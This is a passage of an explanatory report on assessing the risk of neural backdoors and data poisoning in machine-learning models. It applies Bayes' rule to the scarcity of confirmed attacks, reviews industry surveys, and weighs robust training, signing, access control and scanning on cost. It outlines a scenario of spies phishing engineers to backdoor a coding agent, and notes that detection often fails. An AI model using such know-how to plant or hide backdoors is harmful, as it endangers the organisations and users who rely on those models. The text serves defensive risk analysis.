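A backdoor priced at less than $200 is one such sign, because a figure that low nearly always covers only computing. Even the ring's simple backdoor took an engineer two weeks, and delivery could cost far more. Defenders make a similar mistake when they budget for a scanner but not for the people who investigate its alarms.

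Another sign is a list of alternatives that all attack the model. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, discuss research on altering medical scans so that a model reports cancer as benign, or the reverse. Someone who can reach a scan and change it undetected could more easily edit the patient's record. An analyst who compares altering the scan only with other ways of altering scans has mistaken the technique for the goal and will miss the simpler route. A table that gives two routes different payoffs without explaining why may contain the same error.

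An assessment that multiplies probabilities from different experiments needs checking, because the product is reliable only if each probability was estimated assuming the earlier steps succeeded. Otherwise, it can be too high or too low. Suppose half of all lenders are careless, and at those lenders a ring has a 0.5 chance of getting access and, once in, a 0.8 chance that its backdoor survives. At careful lenders, the chances are 0.1 and 0.2. Multiplying the averages, 0.3 and 0.5, gives 0.15, but the true figure is 0.21 because most of the lenders the ring gets into are careless ones, where backdoors are more likely to survive.

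A success rate above 90% usually comes from a laboratory where the researchers controlled the training. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which deceptive inputs worked every time when the attacker knew everything about the model, but at most 33% of the time when the attacker had realistic, partial knowledge. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) compared researchers' assumptions with the answers of 271 people who build AI systems. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 20 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data. But 71.6% of the practitioners said outsiders had no access to their training data, and only 4.7% let outsiders reach both the training data and the model's inputs, as a classic backdoor attack requires.

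That doesn't make the other 95% safe. Some of them trained on public data that an attacker could have poisoned at its source, and 48.1% of all the practitioners fine-tuned models made by someone else.

The survey is also from 2023, before most companies used AI agents. Leaving old figures in an assessment is the last error, and undated prices are a sign of it. By one estimate, the average price of access to a company's network fell by more than two-thirds between 2023 and 2026. An analyst only has to recheck the inputs that could reverse the answer, such as the intrusion's chance of success in the drone case.

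### What to infer from the lack of confirmed attacks

Hardly anyone has publicly confirmed a malicious neural backdoor in real use. Some people conclude that attackers don't use them, and others reply that nobody would notice if they did. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much either side can conclude from so few confirmed cases.

Suppose an analyst starts out thinking it equally likely that attackers used *n* backdoors last year and that they used none. Each backdoor has a chance *d* of becoming public. If there were *n*, the chance that none became public is (1 − d)^n. If there were none, silence was certain. After a year of silence, the chance that there were *n* is therefore

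**(1 − d)^n / ((1 − d)^n + 1)**

A survey of 250 IT and security leaders by the security company HiddenLayer gives a rough upper value for *d*. According to Business Journal Daily's *AI Security Company Releases 2026 Threat Report* (2026), 31% didn't know whether they had suffered an AI security breach in the past year, and 53% admitted withholding a breach report for fear of a backlash. If the other 69% notice every breach and the other 47% report every one, about 32% of breaches become public. The true figure for backdoors is probably much lower, because a company that believes it had no breach may be wrong, and a backdoor in the weights leaves little evidence.

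| Chance that each backdoor becomes public | Was there 1? | Were there 10? | Were there 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 40% | 2% | Almost 0% |
| 5% | 49% | 37% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 50% | 47% | 27% |

Each column starts at 50%. The absence of reported attacks is good evidence against a wave of attacks but almost no evidence against one or two. If a state agency had used a single backdoor against a single target, the record would look the same as it does now.

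The result also puts a rough limit on the risk to one company. If each backdoor has a 5% chance of becoming public, a year with 58 backdoors would have only a 1 in 20 chance of none becoming public. If 10,000 companies have models worth attacking, 58 backdoors a year would mean an annual risk of about 0.6% for each company. If the chance of becoming public is 1%, the limit rises to about 3%.

A clean result is evidence against a backdoor only if the check could have found one. Düzgün's malware scan couldn't detect a backdoor in the weights, so its *d* is zero and the estimate stays at 50%.

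Poor records also keep *d* low. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts and found no standard for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents. EU law requires companies to keep certain AI systems' logs for at least six months, but the paper warns that this may be too short to catch a compromise that an attacker builds up gradually.

### What practitioners report

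Survey results seem very different. In 2025, 26% of organisations in the United States and Britain said they had suffered AI data poisoning (SC Media, *AI data poisoning prevalence examined*, 2025). The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, surveyed 536 practitioners, and 42% said they had observed or experienced adversarial attacks on AI models (Bromiley, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, 2026).

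These figures can't mean that hidden backdoors are common. An organisation that reports poisoning claims to have noticed it. Among 1,000 organisations, 26% would be 260 cases, and if one in 20 published the details, there would be 13 documented attacks. But Pustozerova and colleagues describe a large academic literature and relatively few documented incidents. The respondents probably counted much more than deliberate poisoning, perhaps including bad data, prompt injection and unconfirmed suspicions. The SANS question also listed attacks on models among "AI-enabled" techniques such as deepfakes, so some respondents may have thought it was about attackers' use of AI.

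Surveys that cover causes are more useful. IBM (2026) reports on 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% had a breach that targeted AI models or applications, and the most common causes were compromised plug-ins, applications or programming interfaces and badly configured cloud services, at 27% each. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) adds that 92% of the organisations with AI breaches lacked proper access controls for AI. The most expensive incidents involved extracting training data from a model's answers ($6.07 million on average) and prompt injection ($5.89 million), neither of which requires changing the model.

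In HiddenLayer's survey, the most cited source of AI breaches was malware in public model and code repositories, at 35%, yet 93% of respondents still used such repositories. This again appears to be conventional malware, though the survey doesn't separate it from subtler attacks such as neural backdoors. HiddenLayer and IBM both sell security products, and a security company sponsored the SANS report, so all three companies have some reason to make the threat look large. Their agreement that the weak points are in the systems around the model is more convincing because a company selling model scanners would gain more from finding them in the model itself.

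People's concerns follow roughly the same order. In a survey by the security company Darktrace, 61% named exposure of sensitive data as a top concern about AI, 34% named risks to the model's integrity such as poisoning, and 23% named the AI supply chain (Darktrace's *Chapter 1*). There is little academic evidence on who has these concerns. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that concern about attacks on models was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. They surveyed only 12 people, some of them recruited at a security conference, so this is weak evidence that the people who train models may not be the ones looking for tampering.

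The SANS survey shows why a backdoor might go unnoticed. Among practitioners, 63% said they couldn't see where their organisation used AI models and what those models exposed. Of the organisations that assessed suppliers' AI risks, 47% trusted vendors to manage those risks without an audit, up from 27% a year earlier.

### When a more robust model pays

One defence against attacks on models is to train a model that is harder to fool. Raff and colleagues ask when this is worth the money. Such a model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and training it can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing.

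In their model, *A* is the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. An ordinary mistake costs cₙ and a successful attack costs cₐ. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust one errs on attacks only as often as on anything else. Leaving out the cost of training, the robust model is the better choice when

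**cₐ p (A − z) > cₙ (1 − p) z**

The left side is the harm avoided when attacks fail, and the right side is the harm from the extra mistakes. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the condition reduces to z < pA. If the standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be more than 94.05% accurate, and few robust models come that close to the standard model's accuracy.

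A lender loses more to a fraudster than to an honest borrower who shouldn't have got a loan, because the honest borrower may still repay some of it, while the fraudster has already moved the money abroad. Suppose the lender's classifier checks 100,000 files a year with 95% accuracy, and 100 of the files are attacks. An attack costs $10,000 and an ordinary mistake $500. If making the classifier robust lowers its accuracy by one percentage point, the lender saves $940,000 on attacks and loses about $500,000 on extra mistakes, so the robust model is worth up to about $440,000 a year. If accuracy falls by two points, the lender is $69,000 a year worse off, even if the training is free.

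The calculation overstates the robust model's advantage, because real attacks on ordinary models often fail. It also concerns resistance to deceptive inputs, and training a model to resist them doesn't remove a backdoor.

Raff and colleagues consider deceptive inputs a realistic threat to the average company, but they rate poisoning "unrealistic" when the attacker has limited knowledge of the system and "impractical" when the attacker needs complete knowledge. These ratings are their judgement, based partly on the argument that an attacker who has to modify a lot of data could spend the effort better elsewhere. That argument is weaker now that 250 documents, or a handful of well-chosen examples, can be enough. It still holds for a company that trains on private data and labels it carefully, but it holds less well for the many companies that fine-tune a stranger's model.

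### Limits, review and redesign

It is often cheaper to change the system around the model than the model itself. Raff and colleagues describe a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to approve invoices. Thieves stole photographs, animated them with deepfakes and took $77 million. A better face model might have helped, but Raff and colleagues prefer registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key.

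One suggested defence against poisoning is for whoever labels a training example to digitally sign the example and its label together. If an attacker later changes either, the signature no longer matches. The attacker then has to tamper with the example before it is labelled or get hired as a labeller, which is harder to exploit if several people label each example. Signatures don't help if the example was poisoned at its source, but the company can return to an earlier, trusted version of the data.

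Random checks are useful even if they find no attacks, because they show how large *p* could be. If a reviewer who can recognise an attack checks 300 randomly chosen files and finds none, the lender can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its files are attacks. Lowering that limit to the 0.1% in the example takes about 3,000 files. At $10 a file, that costs $30,000, a modest price for learning whether a robust model is worth considering.

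### Defences that work on both routes

Some defences make both routes more expensive or less rewarding, so they don't simply push an attacker from one to the other.

| Defence | Effect on an intrusion | Effect on a backdoor | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Fewer accounts can reach money and records | Fewer accounts can reach training data, code and weights | Insiders who need the access |
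| Signed data and weights | Exposes malware added to a model file | Exposes swapped weights and altered labels | A model poisoned before signing still passes |
| Recorded origin of data and models | Helps trace a malicious file to its source | Narrows down where the poison entered | Doesn't stop the first attack |
| Limits on what an output may do | Caps what a thief can take | Caps what a wrong answer is worth | Slower service |
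| Scanning the weights | None | Catches some backdoors | Unfamiliar triggers, false alarms |
| Searching for triggers | None | Finds some triggers | Triggers based on meaning |
| Retraining | None | Weakens or removes some backdoors | Some backdoors survive |

Access control is the obvious first step, because only 40% of the organisations in IBM's study used it for AI models and data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends other ordinary software practices, including signing files, loading models in an isolated environment, and keeping a "bill of materials" that lists what went into each model. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that officials and specialists at a government supply-chain meeting also wanted these lists, and noted that a public model can be vulnerable even if it has been downloaded millions of times. Few developers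 can supply a complete list, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites research that found companies often don't track which models their products depend on.

A signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file was safe when it was signed. For example, SolarWinds' customers installed malware that was correctly signed.

A limit on outputs, such as a cap on automatic loans, works against both a stolen login and a backdoor if the company enforces it in the separate system that pays out the money. An intruder on the classifier's own server can remove a cap enforced there. Suppose a cap in the payment system halves the ring's prize to $500,000. The intrusion's value to the ring falls from $230,000 to $80,000, and the backdoor goes from being worth $11,000 to losing $52,000.

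Scanning the classifier for backdoors, by contrast, would leave the ring's best option worth $230,000, because the ring was going to break in anyway.

### When backdoor screening is worth buying

The limit on yearly risk derived from the lack of confirmed attacks is a starting point for estimating how much a defence is worth. Suppose a lender has a 0.6% chance each year of losing $1 million to a backdoor. A scanner that catches 88% of backdoors would save it $5,280 a year on average. If the scanner costs $10,000 a year, including the time spent on false alarms, the lender shouldn't buy it. It would be worth buying if a successful backdoor would cost the lender more than about $1.9 million, or if the yearly risk were above about 1.1%.

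The calculation is very different for a company that supplies the same classifier to 50 lenders, because one scan protects all of them. If a backdoor would cost each lender $1 million, the same $10,000 saves $264,000. The risk is probably higher too, because a popular model is a better target. Screening therefore belongs mainly with whoever trains or distributes the model, and a customer may get more protection by requiring it in the contract than by buying a scanner.

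Raff and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about robust models. They make exceptions for governments, for banks and other high-reward targets, and for companies whose models many customers build on. They also expect that if a company keeps improving its conventional security but not the security of its models, attacking a model will eventually become the easiest way in.

### Harm that no single company would pay to prevent

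A supplier has less reason to buy the scan if its customers bear the losses. The difference between a developer's losses and a country's could be very large. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year that a backdoor in a leading coding model does $100 billion of damage to a country, of which the developer would bear $5 billion. A programme that halves the risk is worth $50 million a year to the country and $2.5 million to the developer. If it costs $20 million a year, the country should want it even though the developer will sensibly refuse to pay for it.

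Banerjee and Aarne expect market incentives alone to leave defences for the most advanced models underfunded, even though developers have a reputation to protect. In their scenario of a backdoored coding agent, most of the damage comes after the backdoor is discovered. Nobody can tell safe code from poisoned code, so the government and companies have to rewrite everything the agent worked on over nine months, at a cost the developer could not pay.

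They propose that the US government run exercises in which intelligence agencies test AI companies' security and private specialists try to poison leading models. They also want voluntary technical standards, a centre where developers and security agencies share information about threats, and government research programmes on detecting tampered models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling models that may be compromised.

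The argument depends on odds that nobody knows. If the chance of disaster is one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, the $20 million programme saves only $5 million a year, and we can't tell from the lack of confirmed attacks which figure is closer. The same argument can also justify any budget if the assumed disaster is large enough.

This uncertainty matters less for measures that also stop conventional attacks. The spies in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario begin by phishing engineers and stealing their credentials, so better protection of developers' networks would be worth paying for even if no state ever planted a backdoor. The case for publicly funded detection research is more speculative, but the research costs little compared with the possible damage, and with a better detector, another year without reported backdoors would be stronger evidence that there were none.
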